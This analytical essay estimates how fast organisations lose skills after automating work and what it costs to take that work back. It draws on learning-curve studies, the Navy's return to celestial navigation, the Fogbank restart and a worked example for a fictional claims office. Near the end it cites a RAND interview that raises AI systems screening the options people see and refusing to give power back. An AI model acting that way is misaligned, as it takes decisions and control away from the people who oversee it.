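David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, followed ambulance crews in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 and linked each emergency run to individual paramedics. The shipyard and aircraft studies lacked such records of who did each job. David and Brachet found that turnover contributed twice as much to organisational forgetting as the fading of individual skill.

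Nobody knows whether that ratio holds elsewhere, but the ratio matters a great deal for an organisation that automates. An organisation that forgets at 5% a month, with two-thirds of that due to people leaving, would forget at about 1.7% a month if it kept everyone.

Some organisations may forget very little. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* analysed seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". Benkard suggests that forgetting matters most where work is labour-intensive, where individual workers do the learning, and where turnover is high. An office with stable staff and good files may therefore forget at a rate closer to the architects' than to Lockheed's. However, the architects kept doing projects throughout, so the study did not test what happens to knowledge that nobody uses for years.

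### When people stop doing the work

Once a machine takes over a process completely, output in human hands is zero, and the experience equation reduces to K(T) = δ^T·K(0), with T in months. Labour per unit on the day people take the work back is then

former labour per unit × δ^(−bT)

With δ = 0.95 and b = 0.32, for example, labour per unit is 22% higher after one year of automation and 81% higher after three. It grows by about 1.7% a month, compounded, and doubles every three and a half years. The fifth year adds 48% of the original labour requirement, more than twice as much as the first.

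This acceleration has to stop when no experience is left. Suppose people made five units a month before automation, so that K was 100. After seven and a half years, K has fallen to 1, its level at the organisation's first unit, and labour is 4.4 times its former level. Further delay makes no difference, because the organisation is already starting from scratch. An organisation that had made only one unit a month would reach this point in under five years, with labour at 2.6 times its former level.

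The labour for the first unit is only part of the reversal cost, which also covers the units that follow. Suppose the organisation returns to five units a month at once and hires enough extra labour to do it. Experience then rebuilds, and t months after the return the extra labour, as a share of normal, is

[1 − (1 − δ^T)δ^t]^(−b) − 1

The last column of the table adds this up over the whole recovery, treating time as continuous.

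| Years of automation | Experience left (100 at the start) | Labour for the first unit (1 before automation) | Total extra labour, in months of normal labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.81 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.68 | 11.0 |
| 7.5 or more | 1 | 4.37 | 12.6 |

The cost of the first unit rises at an increasing rate until it reaches the beginner's level, while the total cost rises fastest at the start and then levels off. An organisation with very little experience needs a lot of labour for its first few units but learns a lot from them. With a budget of six months' normal labour, the budget window closes after about 23 months.

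Which column matters depends on how soon the organisation needs its output. A manufacturer that can build up stock before switching the machine off can plan around the total, but a hospital that loses its software overnight faces the first-unit figure. After three years of automation, a hospital with only as many staff as it had before would do 55% of its former work on the first day. It would also relearn more slowly than the table assumes, because it would be handling fewer cases.

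The published retention rates give very different results for the first unit. The next table keeps b at 0.32 throughout.

| Study | Monthly retention | Experience left after one year | Labour for the first unit after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, ships | 0.75–0.85 | 3–14% | 1.9–3.0 |
| Thompson, ships (Hidalgo's figures) | 0.94–0.97 | 48–69% | 1.12–1.27 |
| Benkard, TriStar | 0.96 | 61% | 1.17 |
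| Architectural engineering firm | Close to 1 | Nearly all | About 1 |

Holding b fixed makes the rows comparable but probably understates the reversal cost. Wright's 0.32 comes from curves that ignore forgetting, which tend to understate learning because some of it only replaces what the factory has lost. Benkard's estimate of b rises to 0.63 when his model allows experience to fade. With that value and a retention rate of 0.96, the first unit takes 36% more labour after one year and two and a half times as much as before after three.

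### How far a production pause resembles automation

In both cases people stop producing, some of them leave, and the manuals may lapse. But even in the TriStar line's worst year Lockheed built four aircraft, so a forecast for five years at zero output extends the curve well beyond the data. The retention rate might also change over such a period. Benkard thinks firms can probably influence it, for example by keeping underused workers instead of laying them off.

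Under automation, people may still watch the machine, correct its mistakes or review a sample of its work, which could preserve some experience. If each unit made under review adds a fraction φ of the experience gained by making it by hand, and the machine's output matches the old human output, experience settles at φ times its former level instead of falling towards nothing. Labour for the first unit then levels off at 2.1 times its former level with φ = 0.1, and at 1.5 times with φ = 0.3.

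None of these studies measures φ. The 70% that carried over between versions of the TriStar is surely too high to use for φ, because workers on both versions did the same kind of manual work. The accountants at AccComp, who sent the program's reports to the tax agency unchecked, probably had a φ close to zero. The supervisors who kept the aircraft lines going during strikes did the work themselves, so their example is better evidence for regular manual practice than for review.

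In other respects automation may be worse than a pause. A paused factory usually keeps its tools and layout, whereas an organisation that automates tends to rebuild the work around the machine. Aircraft makers avoid changing a running line because disruption upsets workers' routines. Benkard reports that Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice. The move during a production run was disastrous, while the move between two runs had little effect. The equation does not account for such disruption.

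An organisation could estimate δ before it automates, provided its output has varied. For example, a claims office with busy winters and quiet summers can check whether cases take longer after a quiet spell, once it has allowed for new staff, new types of claim and new software. After automation, the organisation could estimate φ by having some teams review every case and others review none, then timing both on the same cases without the machine.

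## Two restarts after years of disuse

The TriStar line never went a whole year without output, so its records contain no evidence of how expensive a restart is after a decade without practice. Two American institutions let a skill lapse for about that long and then needed it again. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars after satellite positioning arrived, and later resumed the lessons at little expense. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, stopped making a classified material code-named Fogbank, and later spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make it again.

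Only the Navy had handed its task to a machine. Fogbank production ended after the warhead programme that used it finished. But in both cases people left or never learned the work, and nobody practised it.

### Navigating by the stars again

A navigator finds a ship's position from the stars by measuring their height above the horizon with a sextant, then working through an almanac and volumes of tables. A skilled navigator gets within about 1.5 miles, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, while the Global Positioning System (GPS) is accurate to within feet. GPS reached that accuracy by 1995. In 1998 the Naval Academy in Annapolis cut its required course in celestial navigation and added lessons on computer navigation.

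A few lessons continued until 2006, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement of the return. The length of the gap depends on which group one counts.

| Group | Teaching stopped | Teaching resumed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigators of surface warships | 2006 | 2011 | 5 years |
| Naval Academy students | 2006 | 2015 | 9 years |
| Enlisted navigation staff | 2006 | Planned for 2016 | 10 years |
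| Officer training at universities | 2000 | 2015, as a pilot | 15 years |

Rear Admiral Michael White, then the Navy's head of training, explains in NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) that the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation because training time was short and its new electronic navigation system was complex. Ten years later the electronic system was easier to use and needed less training, and the Navy also worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. Arneson adds that attacks are not the likeliest cause of failure, and that electrical faults and satellite malfunctions can also leave a ship without a position. In October 2026 the British government advised the maritime sector to practise alternatives to satellite navigation, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

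The Naval Academy had little to reconstruct. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials. A standard textbook was in its 15th edition. The Naval Academy still had its sextants, and its offshore sailing team navigated by the stars in a race to Bermuda once its boats were 50 miles from land. Ryan Rogers, deputy chairman of the department that teaches navigation, had studied celestial navigation for two weeks at a naval base in 2004, before the Navy dropped the training. If the Navy had waited another 15 years, most officers of his generation would probably have retired.

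One private effort to preserve the skill failed. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s so that the country would still have teachers if it ever had to switch GPS off. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway told AP, the old navigators had all died. The Merchant Marine Academy trained new people every year, so its knowledge did not depend on one generation.

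The published accounts give the hours of teaching but not the cost. Academy students get three hours of theory within an existing course. The Navy's school for surface warfare officers in Newport teaches the whole procedure, including sextant practice, in 26 hours, according to the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator. If an hour of an officer's time, with a share of the instructor's, costs $100, teaching 1,000 officers would cost $300,000 for the three hours of theory and $2.6 million for the 26-hour course. Once every officer who needs the skill has it, teaching newcomers is a maintenance cost rather than a reversal cost.

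Only the longer course comes close to the former standard. In the 1990s, midshipmen, as the Academy's students are called, had to pass tests with a sextant. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that today's students "do not learn to use the sextant". When an NPR reporter visited a class of 20 that was finishing its first course, an instructor asked who had ever found their position from the stars, and two students raised their hands, neither with much confidence. The short course was still three hours long in 2017, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. The Academy's restart therefore looks easy in large part because it requires less of students than the earlier training did.

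### Making Fogbank again

NNSA wanted Fogbank for the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that it was refurbishing to last another 20 to 30 years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what went wrong and reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the government had made the material in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to produce it had since retired or left. The plant had closed in the 1990s, and contractors had dismantled everything except a small pilot plant for test batches.

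NNSA decided in 2000 to resume production, roughly ten years after the decision to close the plant. It knew it lacked the necessary knowledge, so it planned to open a new plant by March 2005 and spend two years there relearning the process. It also planned to run trials in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute that was easier to make.

All three went badly. The new plant opened about a year late because the schedule was unrealistic and because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. The site was also out of practice, having built no new manufacturing plant in 30 years. NNSA stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003, when other programmes took priority, and resumed a year later with less work than planned. It dropped the substitute at first, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. An internal review of an earlier refurbishment had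 already warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still missed the September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead and delivered it a year later. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited. GAO puts the added cost at $69 million:

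- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute material after all
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready while it had nothing to assemble, including maintaining its technicians' skills

The reversal cost more than $69 million, because that figure covers only spending beyond the plan, and the plan already included a new plant and two years of relearning. On the other hand, the $23 million was a precaution against failure, and a more confident agency might not have spent it.

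The dates help separate lost skill from bad management. If the plant opened around March 2006 and production succeeded in spring 2008, relearning took about two years, which is what NNSA had allowed. The late opening then explains the late warhead, and GAO notes that the two delays match almost exactly. Better management could have avoided the year's delay, but probably not the two years of trials. Even experienced staff would have needed some of those trials in a new plant, and nobody can say how much of the time was due to forgetting without knowing how long the original start-up took.

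In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA says that it "did not lose the recipe" and faced the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, which the retirement of experienced staff made worse. It also says that the new material is at least as good as the old. A separate commentary by the Center disputes a newspaper's view that the delay confirmed fears about vanishing expertise. An official Los Alamos article, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, takes a middle position, saying that most of the original personnel were no longer available and that staff reconstructed the process from historical records.

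These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An agency can own a recipe and still need long trials before the recipe works.

### What nobody wrote down

Practitioners rely on a good deal of tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define this as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters for anyone planning a restart, because a few weeks of documentation would preserve knowledge that staff never wrote down, but they can pass on knowledge they cannot express only by working beside a successor.

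MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. If design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, this knowledge dies with its holders, and building the weapons again would be more like reinventing them than following instructions. The designers they interviewed insisted that computer models had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

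Mackenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence concerns copying. They recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the work, that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain's attempt also took longer than the original.

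The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country was rebuilding after a war and had to create an entire industry to supply the materials, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The British case raises a different difficulty, because Britain was slow even though it had written knowledge and several scientists who had worked on the American bomb. Each scientist may have known only part of the work. An organisation that keeps one expert from each department might similarly find that nobody remembers how the parts fit together.

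MacKenzie and Spinardi do not expect textbook physics to disappear, and they accept that a determined group could build a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument therefore concerns the cost and duration of a restart more than whether one is possible. Fogbank fits this argument, since it was made again only after years of work by people who had records and a pilot plant. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Nick Ritchie (2023) treats a weapons programme more broadly, as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, all of which would have to break down before disarmament became hard to reverse. On his view, a restart that lacked only the tacit knowledge would be much easier than one that also lacked a plant, a budget and a customer.

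Good records can still save a great deal. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the cores of American warheads, is also closed, but its staff documented every process in detail. Jason Kritter (2026), who runs the data division at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that those records now help the laboratory make better decisions. He gives no figure for the saving, and he also calls for deliberately passing on lessons that manuals leave out. People also have to be able to find the records. The laboratory estimates that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index its millions of documents, so it now uses AI for the task.

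### Why one restart cost so much more

The gaps were roughly similar in length. At the retention rate Benkard estimated for the TriStar, both organisations would have kept less than 1% of their experience after ten years, so time alone cannot explain the difference.

| | Celestial navigation | Fogbank |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 to 15 years | About 10 years until the decision to restart, over 15 until production succeeded |
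| Written knowledge | Published textbook, almanac and tables | Few records of a classified process |
| Teachers | Another academy had never stopped | Almost all the experts had retired or left |
| Equipment | The Academy kept its sextants | Plant dismantled, apart from the pilot plant |
| Standard required | Theory for students, full skill for ships' navigators | A match for the original material |
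| During relearning | GPS kept working | Warhead assembly waited |
| Published cost | 3 to 26 hours of teaching per officer | $69 million beyond the plan and a year's delay |

Secrecy probably explains much of why the Navy had more teachers and texts to draw on than NNSA did. Sailors anywhere can learn to use a sextant, and the company Weems & Plath told AP that a few thousand of the instruments still sell each year, mostly to yacht owners who want a backup. Nobody outside the weapons programme could make Fogbank as a hobby, teach it or publish a manual. A firm whose work consists of its own confidential procedures is in a position closer to NNSA's than to the Navy's.

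The Navy also had the advantage of relearning while GPS was still running, so it lost no voyages when a class learned slowly. By contrast, more than a third of the $69 million went to keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

Old stock can sometimes make a restart unnecessary. For another weapon, the B61 bomb, NNSA needed a material that it no longer made. It tried to develop a substitute, but the effort failed and added $11 million to the cost. NNSA avoided restarting production because the military relaxed a requirement and because it could take the old material out of retired bombs.

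Neither case is a controlled test, and the two tasks differ in almost every respect, from the number of people involved to the consequences of a mistake. Poor management also inflated the cost of Fogbank, so a well-run restart might have cost much less. GAO's follow-up found that unrealistic schedules persisted in later warhead programmes. Comparing several restarts within the weapons programme, some with good records and some without, would better show how much records help.

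Even so, the two cases suggest differently shaped curves for R(T). NNSA's cost probably jumped when contractors dismantled the plant, then rose as each remaining expert left. The Navy's cost probably stayed nearly flat, because the Merchant Marine Academy was as able to help in 2015 as in 2006. That depended on others continuing to practise. The US Coast Guard Academy also ended its dedicated course around 2005, though its cadets still used sextants aboard a sailing ship. Coast Guard policy requires crews of the service's largest ships to stay proficient, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, most of their sextants are checked in annual inventories more often than officers on watch use them. If every school had dropped the subject when GPS arrived, the Navy would have had a textbook and sextants, but far fewer people to teach their use.

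## A worked estimate for one office

Neither the sextant classes nor Fogbank gives a cost curve that another organisation could use. An organisation can draw its own by estimating each part of the reversal cost and adding the parts up. The office below is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative.

### Four costs in one formula

Forty caseworkers used to decide benefit claims by hand, and software now decides all of them. The office has moved the caseworkers to other duties, and when one leaves it does not hire anyone to learn the claims work. One worker-month is what a fully skilled caseworker produces by hand in a month, so the office used to produce 480 a year. After T years of automation, returning the claims to people costs, in worker-months,

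R(T) = 480(1 − e^(−0.15T)) + 240e^(−0.15T)(1 − e^(−0.3T)) + 60(1 − e^(−0.2T)) + 20T

The term with 480 is the labor needed to replace caseworkers who have left. They leave at a rate of 0.15 a year, so 14% go in the first year and half within 4.6 years. Replacing one takes 12 worker-months, counting recruitment, a trainer's time and the output lost while the recruit learns, so replacing all 40 would take 480.

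The term with 240 is for relearning by the caseworkers who stay. They forget at Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate of 0.3 a year, and the factor e^(−0.15T) limits the term to those still there. With a relearning rate of 2 a year, the one-worker formula gives a loss of six months of output for a caseworker who has forgotten everything.

The office would need 60 worker-months to rewrite all its manuals, forms and training courses, which go out of date at a rate of 0.2 a year. The last term covers redesigned work. Each year managers adapt the surrounding steps to the software in ways that would take 20 worker-months to undo. This term never levels off because it follows Shu and Wei's assumption that lock-in builds up for as long as the machine runs.

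| Years of automation | Leavers | Relearning | Records | Redesigned work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 11 | 20 | 151 |
| 3 | 174 | 91 | 27 | 60 | 352 |
| 5 | 253 | 88 | 38 | 100 | 479 |
| 10 | 373 | 51 | 52 | 200 | 676 |

(The first row adds up to 152 only because of rounding.) The total grows by about 15 worker-months a month at the start and by fewer than three a month after ten years. Relearning peaks at 92 worker-months after 3.7 years and then falls, because fewer people are left who could relearn. This fall doesn't save the office any labor, because it has to replace the people who can no longer relearn, which takes twice as many worker-months per person.

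If the software failed overnight after one year of automation, the remaining staff could do 64% of the office's former work on the first day. If it failed after three years, they could do 26%, and after five years, 11%.

### When the budget window closes

With a budget of 240 worker-months, half a year's output, the office can afford to reverse the automation for the first 1.8 years. With a budget of 120, the limit would be nine months, and with 480 it would be five years. Doubling the budget more than doubles the time limit because reversal costs grow more slowly over time.

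The next table halves and doubles one quantity at a time and gives the window, in years, for the budget of 240.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Window if halved | Window if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which caseworkers leave | 0.15 a year | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Cost of replacing one of them | 12 worker-months | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Forgetting rate | 0.3 a year | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Cost of relearning everything | 6 worker-months | 2.2 | 1.2 |
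| Cost of rewriting all records | 60 worker-months | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Redesign to undo, per year of automation | 20 worker-months | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The cost of replacing a leaver has the largest effect. Halving turnover helps less than expected because everyone who stays still has to relearn the work. Halving both turnover and forgetting gives a window of 2.8 years.

The redesign term is an average, but real redesigns happen in jumps. Suppose managers made one large change that would take 60 worker-months to undo. If they made it in the first year, the window would close after 1.5 years. If they made it after three years, the window would have closed before the change, at 2.2 years. An office that wants to remain able to reverse its automation can therefore gain several months by postponing a reorganisation.

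### Replacing the guesses with measurements

The office can estimate the forgetting rate from timed trials without the software. *Managing the Human Fallback* proposes measuring skill on tasks that the firm withholds from the AI, or on cases that workers handle alone when the AI fails. Withheld tasks are better because the cases on which software fails are unusually hard. The office should time its caseworkers on a random sample of claims before automation, then repeat the trial every six months with claims of the same kind, scoring errors as well as speed. If output has fallen to 74% of its old level after a year, the forgetting rate is −ln(0.74), or about 0.3 per year.

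A small trial is enough to estimate this quantity. Suppose ten caseworkers average 74% and individuals typically differ from the average by 15 points. The true average probably lies between 65% and 83%, which puts the forgetting rate between 0.18 and 0.44 and the window between 1.6 and 2.0 years. Each trial gives the people in it some practice, so the office should test different caseworkers each time. Otherwise it will underestimate how much the rest have forgotten.

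To measure relearning, the office can leave a trial group on manual claims for three months and record its output every week. At a relearning rate of 2 a year, the shortfall halves in about four months, so the trial would capture only 39% of the output that the group will eventually lose. The office would have to extrapolate the rest.

The office can calculate the leaving rate from staff records, provided it counts only people who have decided claims by hand. The cost of replacing a leaver is harder to estimate. The best evidence is how long past recruits took to reach full speed, which is found only in records from before automation. An office that plans to automate should extract those figures beforehand, since they affect the window more than anything else in the table.

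To test the records, an auditor can pick 20 procedures at random and ask someone who has never seen the software to follow each one on a real claim. At the assumed rate, about four would fail after one year and about nine after three years.

The office can estimate the cost of undoing redesigned work by listing the systems that take input from the software and working out what each would need if people supplied that input. *When Not to Automate*, the protocol from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, includes such a list among its 40 fields, which also cover months of training, years of experience needed and quality of documentation. Several other fields are judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, and nobody has yet measured how closely two analysts would agree on them. The laboratory's staff set the weights by consensus, and their check against past automation decisions has no results yet.

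The protocol also projects its risk scores forward. Each year it adds 0.03 to the score for lost tacit knowledge and 0.05 to the score for regulatory exposure, and it subtracts 0.02 from the score for lost resilience on the grounds that AI grows more reliable. A role with a regulatory score of 0.62 would cross the limit of 0.70 after 1.6 years. But the protocol calculates these scores only one, three and five years ahead, so it approves automation and sets a review after three years. In the fictional office, that review would come more than a year after the budget window had closed, when going back would take 352 worker-months instead of 240.

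### What the measurements miss

These measurements cannot rule out a threshold, like the one in Battu's model, that the office has not yet crossed. If trial groups recover well after one, two and three years, the office learns only that any threshold lies below the level those groups had reached.

Suppose training a recruit takes 12 worker-months as long as at least ten experienced caseworkers remain to teach, and 24 once there are fewer. At the assumed leaving rate, the office drops below ten after 9.2 years, and the reversal cost jumps from 652 to 1,012 worker-months. Every measurement from the first nine years would fit the smooth curve. In this case the office could predict the jump by counting its teachers, but only if it had considered how many it needs.

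Small trials can also miss dependencies. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, advises operators of power, water and similar services on how to disconnect their control systems during an attack, and warns that testing one or a few vital systems may not reveal every dependency. A claims office that sends one type of claim back to people for a week may find that everything works, because staff still use the address checks and payment links that the software maintains for all the other claims.

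The choice of test claims matters too. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI determines which options people see but does not make the decision. If the office draws its trial claims from the software's queue, caseworkers won't see the claims the software has already screened out. A sample of raw applications would avoid this.

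Replacing a leaver is also harder when other employers are hiring. According to the Australian guidance, operators can expect to compete for suppliers and outside specialists in a crisis. If a court banned the software, every office that used it would look for experienced caseworkers in the same month, and the figure of 12 worker-months, measured in quiet times, would be too low.

### Faults that appear too late

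A window of 1.8 years helps only if the office realizes in that time that it wants to go back. Klarna changed course after about 15 months. After the same time, the fictional office would need 183 worker-months to go back. The Dutch tax administration used its fraud-flagging system for six years, and after that long the office would need 528 worker-months, more than twice its budget.

Suppose serious faults come to light at random, at a steady rate. If a fault takes a year on average to appear, there is an 83% chance that it appears before the window closes. The chance is 44% if the average is three years and 25% if it is six. An office that needs six months to organise its return has to see the fault six months earlier, which lowers the chances to 72%, 34% and 19%.

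Forecasts of skill loss may also come too late. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders already saw skills eroding, and more than 60% expected this to become a real threat within three to five years. The fictional office needs to act in less than three years.

The office can shorten the delay by looking for faults. Suppose the software gets one claim in 100 wrong in a way that nobody complains about. If caseworkers decide 100 random claims a month by hand and compare their results with the software's, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one such error in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. If a caseworker decides 50 claims a month, this takes 24 worker-months a year. The same claims can serve as the timed trials and give the caseworkers some practice. The method fails once the caseworkers can no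 longer tell which of two answers is right, so the office needs to start while they still can.

### What it costs to keep the window open

Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. To pass, it has to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and working arrangements for people to deliberate. Their report also proposes measures of who holds power, taken from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. It is minimal if it would lose that power if any member left. In the fictional office, a caseworker and a supervisor once formed a minimal decisive coalition for each claim, but now the software decides alone.

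Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A government that is handing over one decision after another would get a warning from these measures. They would not help an office that has already handed over all its claims, because its coalitions are the same after ten years as after one, while the labor needed for reversal rises from 151 to 676 worker-months.

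In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control could become permanent. The AI systems in charge might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and it would be expensive to remove systems embedded everywhere. The office's formula estimates the cost of lost skills and embedded systems, but it applies only if managers can still switch the software off.

Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking. An office could find out which by planting known errors and counting how many its staff catch. According to RAND, Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

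How much skill a profit-seeking firm would choose to keep is the subject of *Managing the Human Fallback*. In its model, the AI fails with probability π in each period, and a worker then does the task alone. The firm chooses the worker's engagement h, from 0 to 1, which is how much of the workflow passes through the worker as review, hands-on work or escalated cases. For a worker who is less capable than the AI, skill changes in one period by

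(1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (AI's capability − worker's skill)

where γ is the rate of erosion and φ the strength of learning. Skill holds steady when the square bracket is zero, which requires

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

The paper's numerical examples mostly use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. With those values, the worker needs 57% engagement if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. The extra engagement replaces the practice people used to get from failures.

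However, the firm has less reason to engage its workers because it needs them less as a fallback. In the model, the firm aims for the skill level at which a little more skill would raise the worker's wage by as much as it would raise the firm's earnings during failures, after allowing for the output the firm gives up now by involving a weaker worker. In one of the paper's examples, the AI's capability is 0.5 and the firm expects it to fail 35% of the time in the next period, which gives a target skill of 0.25. If the firm expects failures 30% of the time, the target drops to 0.08 and the firm stops engaging workers altogether. A more capable AI that failed just as often would not change the target.

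This argument depends on people learning from failures. If they learned only by working alongside a functioning AI, the paper's general formula would put the necessary engagement at 38% whatever the failure rate. Better reliability would then not make skill harder to preserve, though the firm would still want less of it.

The firm in the model also values skill only for when the AI fails. A skill target of half the AI's capability may be enough for that, but far too low for an office that wants to take all its claims work back from the AI and do it as well as before.

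The result changes if workers can change employers. A firm may then train people to attract them, or rely on a rival to train them. In one example with two identical firms, one engages its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker. The other does not engage its workers at all, later draws on the skill its rival has built, and earns 7.73. An office in the second position has a low cost per leaver for as long as its rival keeps training. A ban that forced both to return at once would remove that advantage.

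Suppose every caseworker in the fictional office spends half a day a month deciding claims by hand, and that this halves the forgetting rate. The practice takes 11 worker-months a year. After three years it has taken 34 worker-months and lowered the reversal cost by 35, so the net saving is only about one worker-month even if the office is certain to return to manual work. Halving the forgetting rate is also a generous assumption, since people in Park and colleagues' simulations who did a fifth of their tasks unaided still kept less than a third of full capability.

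Keeping two caseworkers on manual claims full time would take 24 worker-months a year, minus the value of the claims they decide. If they could teach recruits well enough to halve the cost of replacing a leaver, the reversal cost after three years would be 87 worker-months lower, and keeping them would have taken at most 72. On these figures, keeping two teachers is a better use of staff time than drills for everyone, though a single resignation would leave the office with only one.

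Some employers build practice into ordinary work, which may cost less than separate drills. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists settings where workers don't use AI, a minimum number of cases workers must complete unaided before they get access to AI, and rules that require workers to commit to a judgement before they consult it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

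### Rules that already require manual practice

Nuclear power has the most exact rules. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Operators also take a practical test every year. Where the plant's design allows, they must practise controlling the steam generators or their water supply by hand every year, and dealing with a malfunctioning automatic control system every two years. They can do some of this on a simulator.

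The rule requires the same 40 hours whether the operator has missed one quarter or six, so it treats relearning time as fixed. This is reasonable because operators who are not working shifts must still pass the yearly test, and because licences expire after six years unless the operator applies to renew them. The fictional office has no yearly test and no licences that expire.

If the office required 56 hours of practice a quarter from all 40 caseworkers, it would spend about 56 worker-months a year. Over three years that would be 168 worker-months, to avoid only 91 worker-months of relearning. Reactor operators work the required shifts as part of their normal job, so the requirement costs their employer little, and an operator who is out of practice could cause an accident on the first day.

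According to Ship Inspection's *What does SOLAS require regarding the use of steering gear at sea?*, the international convention on ship safety requires crews who use automatic steering in heavy traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous conditions to be able to take manual control immediately, with a qualified helmsperson ready to take over. Crews must also test manual steering after using the automatic system for a long time, but that test checks the equipment more than the helmsperson's skill.

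Elsewhere the demands are mostly advice. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, which the US cyber security agency issued with the FBI and two other federal bodies, urges operators of critical infrastructure to practise running their systems by hand and to test their backup arrangements routinely. In May 2026 the agency went further with CI Fortify, an initiative that the American Hospital Association (2026) says includes practising the move to manual systems in case components stop working. The Australian guidance, part of the same initiative, advises operators to plan how they would manage in isolation for an extended period and to keep a printed copy of the plan.

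ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, has updated its self-assessment guides for medical practices on failures of electronic health records (ONC, 2025). Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime* lists some of the recommendations, including keeping paper forms available, training and testing staff on outage procedures, and reviewing recovery plans every year. These measures would lower the records term in the office's formula, but staff who fill in forms by hand do not practise the judgement that software has taken over.

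The Australian guidance also tells operators to identify the customers who depend on them most and to set a minimum level of service based on their needs. The office could do the same for urgent claims. If these make up a third of the total, the formula implies that, for the first 2.4 years after automation, the remaining staff could handle all of them on the first day without software. The office could check this by having all 40 caseworkers decide claims by hand for one day a year, which would take about two worker-months.
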